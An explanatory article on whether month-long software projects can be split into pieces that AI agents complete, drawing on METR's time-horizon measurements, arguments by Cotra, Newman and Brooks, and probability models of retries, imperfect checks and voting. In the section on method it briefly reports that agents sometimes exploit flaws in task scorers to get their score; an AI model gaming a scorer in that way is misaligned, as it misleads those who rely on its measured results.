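# Whether month-long software projects can be divided into short tasks that AI agents already handle

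## How the length of a software task is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer in a series of steps, which for software work include reading files, writing code, running a program and looking at the error message. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and starts or stops its sessions. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long job, the agent loses much of what it has read and done because it no longer fits in the window, unless the harness keeps a record. Programmers check software largely with automatic tests, small programs that run the new software on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An agent can run these tests without waiting for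 a person.

By November 2026 the leading agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Many real projects take months or years. One proposal for closing the gap is decomposition. A planner, either a human or an AI, divides the project into pieces, each with its own instructions and test of success. The planner gives the pieces to agents, accepts or rejects their work, and joins the results. Whether agents that can handle week-long tasks could complete a month-long project this way depends first on what "a week" means. That figure comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and is based on METR's method for measuring task length.

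### The time horizon

METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It rates an AI agent by its time horizon, which is the task length at which METR's method predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

The method starts with a collection of tasks; Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that took one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one task of about an hour, the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another, and must work out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the programmer has to make a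 program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast while keeping all its functions. Every task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so one success in two hours and another in eight make a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Some tasks have no usable timings, so their lengths are estimated by an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version of the suite have such estimates.

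Next, the agents attempt each of the same tasks several times. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six runs per task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scorer to get its score. Each run then counts as a success or a failure. If a scorer gives points on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

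The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. The formula of Kwa and colleagues, slightly rearranged, is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fit supplies for each agent. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve yields a horizon for other success rates, and Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

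The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes, and that the formula's assumption is close to right outside this range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Similarly, cutting a five-hour piece of work into half-hour pieces should help an agent a good deal, but cutting a half-hour piece into three-minute pieces would make each one barely easier.

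Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, a little over four 40-hour weeks. A month-long project is therefore one that would take one skilled person about 167 working hours without AI. A large team might finish the same project in a few days, but the horizon is based on how long one person would need.

### What a horizon of one week does not mean

A time horizon of one week measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. In a note for METR on common misreadings, one of the original study's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

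A user also can't assume that the agent will complete any given task of that length or shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore a rough guide to difficulty, and an agent given a piece of a project of the right length may fail however many times it retries. The METR note also mentions tasks that are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of length, far more than METR has.

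Prior knowledge matters more for long projects. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times start without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day. Most professional work is different, because a programmer who has maintained a code base for years knows where things are and why. To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A repair that takes a maintainer one hour can therefore be a task of 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale.

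Someone who starts a month-long project as a newcomer is an insider by the third week and works faster as a result. Accumulated knowledge is what such a worker learns about the project by working on it, whether or not it is written down. For most of the history of METR's suite, its tasks could involve little of this knowledge because few of them were long enough. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that took eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

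Real work is also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as scarce resources or an environment that changes during the work. They found that agents did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Naam, an author and investor, calculated 80% horizons from data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the two companies. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), these horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for comparable models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

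The comparison is loose, partly because Naam inferred the long horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR measurements of those models. And if the companies count the time of employees who know their own projects, the factor of five to 18 between maintainers and contractors could explain a good part of the gap. The gap would still be just as large for anyone who wants to give real work to an agent.

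### A thousand one-hour problems

METR also wants each task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could work on the problems in parallel. A search through ten million words of text can be divided in the same way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

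The rule is sensible, since without it anyone could produce a "year-long" task by joining short ones together. But it means that the horizon measures work that is hard to split, and a project's total hours don't show whether it is that kind of work. For example, a company might plan two projects that would each take one programmer a month, or 167 hours. The first is to convert 167 old reports to a new format, at an hour each. The second is to build a new database engine, in which the way data is stored on disk affects the speed of every query and the recovery after every crash. By METR's rule, the first is a one-hour task, and agents could have done it in 2025. The second may well be a true month-long task, about four times longer than the leading models' horizon.

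Most software projects lie somewhere between these two, and it is unclear whether "trivially" covers them. Different people can build a web shop's catalogue, payment system and stock database at the same time, but only after someone has settled how these parts exchange data, and someone will have to find out why the finished parts show different prices for the same item. If this coordination and repair takes little effort, the horizon understates what agents can do with large projects, but if it takes up most of the month, dividing the project gains very little.

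A horizon is measured for a model together with its harness, which METR calls a "scaffold". METR's standard procedure includes choosing a suitable harness for each model before the measured runs begin. A harness could contain an AI planner and a hundred agents working under it. If that arrangement completed month-long tasks half the time, it would have a horizon of a month under METR's method, even if no single agent in it could go beyond a week. Division by an AI planner is therefore one way the horizon might grow. If a human planner divided the project instead, it would still get built, but the horizon would not change.

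### Where the horizon stands

The 50% horizon grew steadily at first, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Estimates for single models then became increasingly uncertain, because the suite had few tasks long enough for the models to fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached roughly 12 hours in February 2026, and Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results. Correcting a single modelling mistake, which METR (2026)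 explained in March, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026 and which uses a new suite of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, including a few that call for judgment, on which the models did much worse. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, nearly twice the pace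 of 2019 to 2025.

"About a working week" is best treated as a rough figure, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Few organisations can pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same exercise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which is still well short of the 167 hours in a working month.

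The central estimate of the present horizon is 40 hours. A month of work, about 167 hours, is a little over four times that, or about two doublings. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, the formula implies that a single agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on a month-long task roughly 19% to 25% of the time. It would reach 80% only on tasks of seven to ten hours, about a working day. Both estimates apply a ratio from early-2025 models to much newer ones. The estimate for month-long tasks also assumes that the success curve keeps its shape at a length for which there is little data.

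There are two opposing views on whether agents could complete a month-long project if it were divided into shorter tasks. One is that the project consists mostly of such tasks, and that a competent planner can find where to divide them. Agents that can handle a day or a week of work would then already have the skill the project needs, and the remaining problem would be organising the work.

The other answer is that long projects take a long time because of the architecture, integration, and accumulated knowledge that connect their parts. Dividing such a project into short tasks would shift the difficulty to planning the tasks and combining the results, and finishing it would still require an agent that can handle the whole project.

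## Judging whether a project can be divided at all

In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, argued that long software projects consist mostly of shorter tasks. She starts with a one-hour task, such as finding out why a single test fails. Several people could not usefully share it by having one add a print statement, another read the error message and a third change a line, because each step depends on what the last one revealed and on the exact state of the code. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts still depend on each other. The rules of the game depend on how the graphics work, and whoever handles the keyboard ends up changing the main loop. One person working for a day would probably finish it fastest.

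Dividing a project starts to help when the work takes about a month. One programmer could build an online shop alone, but a team would finish sooner with one member working on the checkout and another on the stock pages. A programmer working alone may also benefit from writing a design document and a list of what remains. Teams nearly always divide projects of several person-years. Cotra concludes that very few tasks take a year in the way that a debugging task takes an hour, though a mathematician's year spent on one hard conjecture may be an exception. Most software projects of many person-months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

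If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks should be able to make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, other agents would complete the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to know the whole project. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes the same argument and tentatively guesses that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

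The leading agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete four times out of five, is probably seven to ten hours. It would have to grow roughly eight to eleven times before they could complete 80-hour tasks that consistently.

Cotra herself thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work. Even in projects that track every goal on a ticket, people do better work when they have a sense of the whole project, which tickets don't fully capture. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might take two months. An agent that can do each short task may therefore still be unable to divide the project into those tasks.

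Cotra's guess implies that planning is a third of the total work. If the same share holds for a month-long project, planning it is a task of about 56 hours. On the success curve of Kwa and colleagues, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would then have a 42% to 44% chance of producing a good plan, against 19% to 25% for doing the whole project alone. Agents would still have to complete the pieces, so division would help only if they rarely failed at those or could cheaply try again. The one-third share is an offhand guess, but the calculation shows how much depends on how long planning takes. Cotra also points out that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, and could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate. She thinks division might therefore work for more projects than people expect.

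### Team time and solo time

Cotra also passes on a conjecture that her colleague Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, posted on X. He proposed that team time, the calendar time a large team would need for a task, might measure the task's intrinsic difficulty better than solo time, the working time one person would need alone.

For example, suppose that a 167-hour project begins with 20 hours of design and ends with 22 hours of joining the parts, and that only one person at a time can usefully do either. The 125 hours in between divide evenly. One person needs 167 hours, or about 21 working days. Five people need 20 + 25 + 22 = 67 hours, a little over eight working days. In general,

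team time = s + (L − s)/n

where L is the solo time, s is the part of it that has to happen in sequence, and n is the number of people.

If team time is the right measure of difficulty, this project is about as hard as a 67-hour task that nobody can split. Agents that could do such tasks half the time would also complete the project half the time, and METR, which counts solo time, would record a success on a 167-hour task. The measured horizon would jump by a factor of 2.5 without the agents getting any better. The factor grows with the size of the project, and it is 40 if a large team can finish ten person-years of work in three months. The horizon in solo time should therefore double faster and faster, even if the horizon in team time doubles at a steady pace. The two times had been nearly the same in METR's suite because its tasks took at most about 20 hours. Cotra expected them to start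 diverging at about the time she wrote.

It is hard to tell whether they have. The leading horizon roughly tripled between February and November, but METR changed its task suite in between. Cotra had guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR also leaves out tasks that people can trivially split. Team time and solo time differ most on those tasks, so its chart could miss much of the effect. METR's July survey of ways to measure agents' ability (METR, 2026) did not include team time.

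Calendar time can overstate a project's difficulty because it includes waiting. Kwa (2026) ran an exercise at METR in which three researchers spent two hours pretending to have agents with a 200-hour horizon. Most people estimated that they would get three to five times as much work done as with the agents of February 2026, whose horizon was about a seventeenth as long. Kwa then sketched a future research project that would take 42 days but contain only about eight hours of agent work. Most of the remaining time would go to running experiments, waiting for access to an unreleased model, and reviews, including 14 days for an AI company to check the findings. Team time would be a better guide to difficulty if it excluded hours when nobody is working.

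### What workers learn along the way

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, who built the first version of Google Docs with two friends, takes the opposite view from Cotra's. A programmer who finishes one piece of a large project may also have learned how the existing code behaves, found a handy way to test it, or noticed something about the data. Twenty small lessons like these from different parts of the project may eventually lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. If every piece goes to a separate agent whose memory disappears at the end, no agent has all the lessons that could prompt that rethinking.

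Newman argues against the claim that an agent able to plan, divide and correct its work over a month can do so over any period simply by reapplying the same skills. His evidence is two of his own projects.

The first began in 2005, when he, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter spent about four months, or roughly one person-year in total, on Writely, which later became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server, Carpenter wrote the toolbar and other controls, and Schillace built the web page that connected all the parts. Some of the work was difficult, such as merging changes when several people edited the same document. But they could keep the entire system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up or put them off.

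The second was Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011. A team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system that analyzed huge quantities of log data to find faults in web applications. The system ran on thousands of servers, and repairing its faults one at a time would not have kept it going. Engineers had to find patterns in a month of incidents, then find one safe change that would remove a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding on a new direction and then years following it, in steps small enough for the team to handle. Newman says the skills that produced Writely would have been far from adequate for this work and would often have got in the way. He expects AIs that have mastered one-year projects to still find larger ones hard, so he forecasts that software engineering will be automated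 relatively late.

The comparison is good evidence that a very large project needs abilities that a small one does not, but it is weaker evidence about month-long projects. Writely was about 12 times as large as a month-long project, and three people divided it with hardly any planning. But each of them stayed for the full four months and could ask the other two whenever a piece didn't fit. Writely therefore supports Cotra's claim that projects of this size can be divided, but not the idea that the workers could be replaced after every piece.

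A reader with experience of language-model research replied to Newman that projects in that field last three to four months on average and rarely more than nine. The reader said that exceptions such as GPT-4 took a little longer but were "highly decomposable", and concluded that AI research in industry is unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole. If that is right, 100 person-years is the wrong standard for AI research. Newman's point about lost learning still applies, since a researcher can learn a great deal in four months that changes the rest of the project.

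### Communication and dependency

Software managers faced the same question long before there were agents. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished work that people can divide perfectly from work they cannot divide at all. Twice as many workers can pick a field of cotton in half the time, but bearing a child takes nine months however many women take part. Brooks thought that many software tasks could not be divided because debugging is sequential.

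Much other work can be divided, but only if the workers communicate. Brooks split the added work of communication into training and coordination. Every new worker needs training, so the effort spent on training rises in proportion to the number of workers. If each worker also has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain, which is 10 for five people and 300 for 25.

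The table below adds this communication time to the earlier example, assuming that each pair of workers spends one hour talking during the project. With n workers, each person loses n − 1 hours. The online shop and the database engine are both 167-hour projects, but the shop has 42 hours of work that must happen in sequence and the engine has 150.

| People | Links | Online shop: team time | Database engine: team time |
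|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 71 hours | 157 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 64 hours | 161 hours |
| 25 | 300 | 71 hours | 175 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 94 hours | 199 hours |

A team of about 11 finishes the shop soonest. A team of 25 takes as long on the shop as a team of five, and longer on the database engine than one person working alone. So "a large team" in Cunningham's conjecture should probably mean a team of the best size for the project.

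If 25 agents report only to a planner, they need 25 communication links instead of the 300 needed to connect every pair. But the planner then has to notice and understand every problem that two programmers would have settled between themselves, and tell both agents. Each new agent also has to learn the project by reading, so the training time Brooks described remains.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose describing a project's structure before work starts, using two measures. The amount of work is the number of stages that someone can check separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before. A hundred independent renames in a code base are a lot of work with almost no depth. A migration that changes the database schema, then the storage code, then the API (the interface other programs use)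 and then the client program has only four stages, but each after the first depends on the one before.

A team can't finish a project faster than its longest chain of dependent tasks allows. A hundred independent renames at six minutes each take one person ten hours, but a hundred people can finish them in six minutes. A migration with four ten-hour stages, each depending on the one before, takes 40 hours however many people work on it. A bad schema in the first stage can also spoil the other three, whereas a bad rename doesn't affect the other renames.

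Peng and colleagues stress that neither number is a fixed property of the task, because both depend on how someone has chosen to divide it. A planner who settles the details of the API on the first day allows one agent to write the client while another is still working on the storage. This shortens the chain, but if the API turns out to be wrong, both agents have to start again. The way work is divided can also add dependencies. If a single agent does all hundred renames in one session, its early mistakes and leftover text stay in the context window and can affect later renames, even though the renames don't otherwise depend on each other.

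A deep project isn't necessarily hard. Peng and colleagues give the example of a migration with explicit instructions and strong checks between stages, where each stage may be easy. Independent repairs can still be hard if the errors are ambiguous. How long the work takes a person doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Whether human teams are a fair guide to agents

Cotra's argument rests largely on what human teams do with projects of different lengths. Team members usually stay until the end, know roughly what the customer wants, and can ask each other questions in person. METR's self-contained tasks provide little evidence about whether agents can work like this, since none of them involves a back-and-forth with a person. METR pointed out in its January note that most human tasks that take months require collaboration. Even an agent with a three-year horizon might still need the feedback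 a manager would give a human employee to do a three-year project.

Some of the knowledge a team needs to coordinate its work is trivial. In the exercise with imaginary 200-hour agents, Cunningham pictured his work as a graph, with his preferences and the data at one end, the final report at the other, and the processing stages in between. He found the details hard to settle. Several software libraries or page layouts are often equally good, but all the pieces have to use the same one. When he corrected an output, the agent would have to store the correction and apply it to relevant later work, and it was unclear what should happen if the correction came from a misunderstanding. Human teams settle many such matters in conversation, often without meaning to.

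Newman's argument also makes a questionable assumption, that when a worker is discarded its knowledge is lost. That depends on the harness, since an agent can write notes on what it has learned and the harness can pass them to the agent that does the next piece. The pieces can also be longer now. When Newman wrote, the leading horizon was about two hours, and a month-long project divided into pieces of that length has more than 80 of them, with nearly as many handovers. With 40-hour pieces, it has four or five. Agents would fail at about half of pieces that long, so a cautious planner would use shorter ones, but each worker could still see much more of the project than was possible when Newman wrote.

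Another exchange suggests that the experience of human teams may understate how far projects can be divided. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) reported seeing agents complete software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people months or years and whose results were easy to check. A reader replied that these tasks might just be easy to divide, and proposed testing a project by asking how short T could be if an unlimited supply of people had to finish it, each working for only T hours.

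The reader thought a few days might be enough to rebuild an existing program that comes with tests, because a newcomer can pick a failing test, see what the original program does, and write the missing part. The reader also expected a crowd of such newcomers to make a huge number of mistakes wherever there were no tests, and to leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what agents were producing.

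Greenblatt evidently wrote the reply to this himself, since its writer defends the post and describes his own harness, which mostly divides tasks. He broadly agreed, but added that agents may soon be especially good at heavily divided work, perhaps better than any human. They could become good at leaving notes for other copies and at picking up the state of a project from limited context. He thought they were already extremely good, compared with people, at understanding a complicated situation from a reasonably clear written description. He would also cap the total work at about 100 times what the task normally needs, which still allows 16,700 hours for a month-long project, because unlimited labour could solve some tasks in absurd ways. He was very uncertain how much agents could achieve this way on AI research, the work he cares most about.

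He differs from Newman mainly in his condition that someone has written the situation down. Programmers can easily record a decision about the database schema, but they are much less likely to record a vague sense that the data looks odd, because they don't yet know that it matters. Agents could record far more of these impressions than people do, but a later agent would then have to find the one useful remark among thousands.

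### Questions to ask of a project

A planner has to look at the particular project, and these questions cover most of what matters:

- **What is the longest chain of pieces that have to wait for each other?** This sets the shortest possible time for the project, however many agents work on it. If one piece in the chain is far longer than the agents' horizon and nobody can see how to split it, division hasn't removed the main difficulty.
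- **How long would it take to settle how the pieces fit together?** For an online shop it might take a day or two. For a database engine it could be most of the project. Planning is a task like any other, and an AI planner may fail at it.
- **Is finishing one piece likely to change the plan for the others?** Converting the 40th of 167 reports probably won't change how anyone should convert the 41st. In a project where the first few weeks are mainly a way of finding out what to build, a detailed division on the first day is mostly guesswork.
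- **How long would a competent stranger need to take over, with only the written notes?** If the answer is an hour, agents can come and go. If it is a week, replacing the worker after each eight-hour piece would waste most of the effort.
- **Which small choices have to match across the pieces, and has anyone written them down?**
- **Can someone tell that a piece is wrong before other pieces depend on it?** An agent can redo a faulty schema in a few hours if a test catches it at once. If the fault first appears in the finished client program, the storage code and the API may have to change too.

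## Choosing the size of the pieces

Agents succeed far more often at an hour of work than at a week of it, so dividing a project into smaller pieces makes each piece more likely to succeed. It also creates more pieces, and all of them usually have to work for the project to succeed.

If each of n pieces succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^n. Ten pieces that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 35% of the time. A hundred pieces at 99% do only slightly better, at 37%. Making the pieces ten times smaller therefore helps much only if agents fail less than a tenth as often on the smaller ones, or if someone catches the failures.

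### A half-life for agents

A simple rule for how often agents fail on tasks of different lengths comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's own. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

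2^(−t/H)

where H is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 40-hour horizon completes one week of work half the time, two weeks a quarter of the time and three weeks an eighth of the time. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

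Ord explains the constant rate by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks. The agent has to get every subtask right, and it is bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. His rule fitted METR's early-2025 results about as well as METR's own curve did, using one parameter per agent instead of two.

Under this rule, dividing a task into pieces does not by itself change an agent's chance of completing it. The agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

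### A month of work in 21 pieces

For example, take an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a month-long project, rounded up from 167 hours to 168 so that it makes 21 working days of eight hours. If the agent does the whole project in one go, its chance of success is

2^(−168/40) = 2^(−4.2) = 0.054

or about 5%. If the planner cuts the project into 21 eight-hour pieces, the chance for each piece is

2^(−8/40) = 0.871

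and the chance that all 21 succeed is 0.871^21, which is again 0.054.

Now suppose a perfect check shows whether each finished piece works, and the planner allows up to three attempts at each. An attempt fails with probability 0.129, so all three fail with probability 0.129³, or about 0.0022. Each piece then succeeds with probability 0.9978, and all 21 succeed about 96% of the time.

The retries add only about three attempts on average, raising the total from 21 to about 24. If the same perfect check were available only for the finished project, three attempts at the whole project would raise the chance of success from 5% to only 15%. Getting one good result would take about 18 attempts on average, which is work that would take a person more than 3,000 hours. Dividing the project helps in this example mostly because the planner can throw away eight hours of bad work instead of a month of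 it.

Real checks miss things. If this one misses one failure in ten, each attempt can end in three ways:

- The work is sound (87.1%).
- The work is faulty and the check catches it, so the agent can try again (11.7%).
- The work is faulty and the planner accepts it (1.3%).

The chance that a piece ends up sound within three attempts is

0.871 × (1 + 0.117 + 0.117²) = 0.984

and the chance for all 21 is about 71%. Further attempts would hardly help. Even with no limit on them the figure is only 73%, because nearly all the remaining failures are faults that the planner has already accepted.

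These figures are based on the assumptions that pieces and repeated attempts succeed or fail independently, that the check never rejects correct work, and that dividing the project and combining the results takes no extra effort.

### Cheap retries and costly boundaries

The table below repeats the calculation for other sizes, with up to three attempts at each piece. The last column shows the results with a perfect check on every piece but an illustrative 1% chance of an unnoticed error at each boundary between pieces. For example, one piece might send a price in cents while the next reads it as dollars.

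| Size of piece | Pieces | Perfect check | Check misses 1 failure in 10 | Perfect check, 1% loss at each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 hours | 1 | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| 42 hours | 4 | 55% | 44% | 54% |
| 21 hours | 8 | 79% | 60% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 14 | 91% | 68% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 21 | 96% | 71% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 84 | 99.7% | 74% | 43% |
| 1 hour | 168 | 99.9% | 75% | 19% |

If checks are always right and dividing the project adds no work, smaller pieces are always better, because the agent redoes less work after each failure and is less likely to fail on every attempt at a piece. Agents completed Greenblatt's massive software tasks with only moderately sophisticated harnesses. Those tasks come close to this case, since Greenblatt limited his claim to work that is easy and cheap to check.

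With a check that misses one failure in ten, making the pieces smaller can raise the project's chance of success only to about 75%. Smaller pieces don't change the total amount of failure in the project, and a tenth of it gets past the check. The effect is the same as making the project a tenth as long and not checking it. A planner who already has eight-hour pieces would gain at most four percentage points by making them smaller. To reach 95%, the planner would need a check that misses fewer than about one failure in 50.

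The last column shows why larger pieces can work better. Two-hour pieces create 83 boundaries, and if each has a 1% chance of going wrong, together they do far more damage than retries can repair. The best size at that rate is about 12 hours. If only one boundary in a thousand went wrong, the best size would be about five hours.

Writing specifications takes time too. If describing a piece and its test takes half an hour, 21 pieces need about ten hours of writing and 168 pieces need 84 hours, half the length of the project. A larger piece also lets the worker see more of the project, which matters if Newman is right in Second Thoughts that small lessons from different places together lead to a change of plan.

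### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme test of dividing a task into small pieces. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

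Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the harness passed to the next agent. The researchers chose a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, because its low price more than made up for its mistakes.

Voting took the place of a check. For each move, the harness asked for fresh answers until one answer had three more votes than any other. If an agent gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

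1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Roughly one in a thousand short answers was wrong, so a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. With a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The full run made no errors.

The harness also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Both faults were signs that the model had become confused, and they tended to occur together. When the harness accepted such answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

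If each agent makes only one move, the compute needed for voting grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves. But it grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each agent. An agent that makes 1,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move gets the whole sequence right only 37% of the time, and a vote would have to compare entire sequences. Giving each agent one move also keeps its context short, and Meyerson and colleagues point out that a model becomes less reliable as its own earlier output fills the context window.

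The experiment shows that a long chain of dependent steps doesn't by itself make a task fail. Every move in the puzzle builds on the one before, so the chain is as long as it could be. But the work divided perfectly between agents, because each one needed to know only the position of the 20 disks, which fits in a short message.

The agents also didn't have to plan, because every prompt contained a strategy known to work and each step was tiny. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this finely, or whether finding the division would take too much computation. In a preliminary extension, agents voted on how to divide a problem as well as on the answers, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

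Software work lacks most of these advantages. Two correct versions of a checkout page will almost never match exactly, so an automatic vote would need another model to judge whether they do the same thing. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If most agents misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

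### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. In terms of the horizon, the chance of success becomes

2^(−(t/H)^k)

where k = 1 gives the constant rate and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Agents therefore do better on tasks longer than their horizon than the constant rate implies, and worse on shorter ones.

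This changes the example considerably, because division replaces one long task with many short ones. The table uses the same 40-hour horizon.

| 168-hour project | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project, one attempt | 5% | 19% |
| One eight-hour piece, one attempt | 87% | 77% |
| 21 pieces, one attempt each | 5% | 0.4% |
| 21 pieces, three attempts, perfect check | 96% | 77% |
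| 21 pieces, three attempts, check misses 1 failure in 10 | 71% | 44% |

If an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task, dividing the project without checking the pieces is much worse than leaving the agent alone. Dividing it with good checks is still much better than either, but takes more attempts. Five attempts at each piece with a perfect check would bring the overall success rate back to about 99%.

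The calculation assumes that every new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. That would be true if agents mostly misunderstand the instructions or choose a bad approach early in a task, and usually finish if they get past that point. But METR's success rates don't show when in a run an agent failed. Ord had also already pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be easier than others, with a lower chance of failure per hour of work. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, the average rate will then appear to fall, because the easy tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths.

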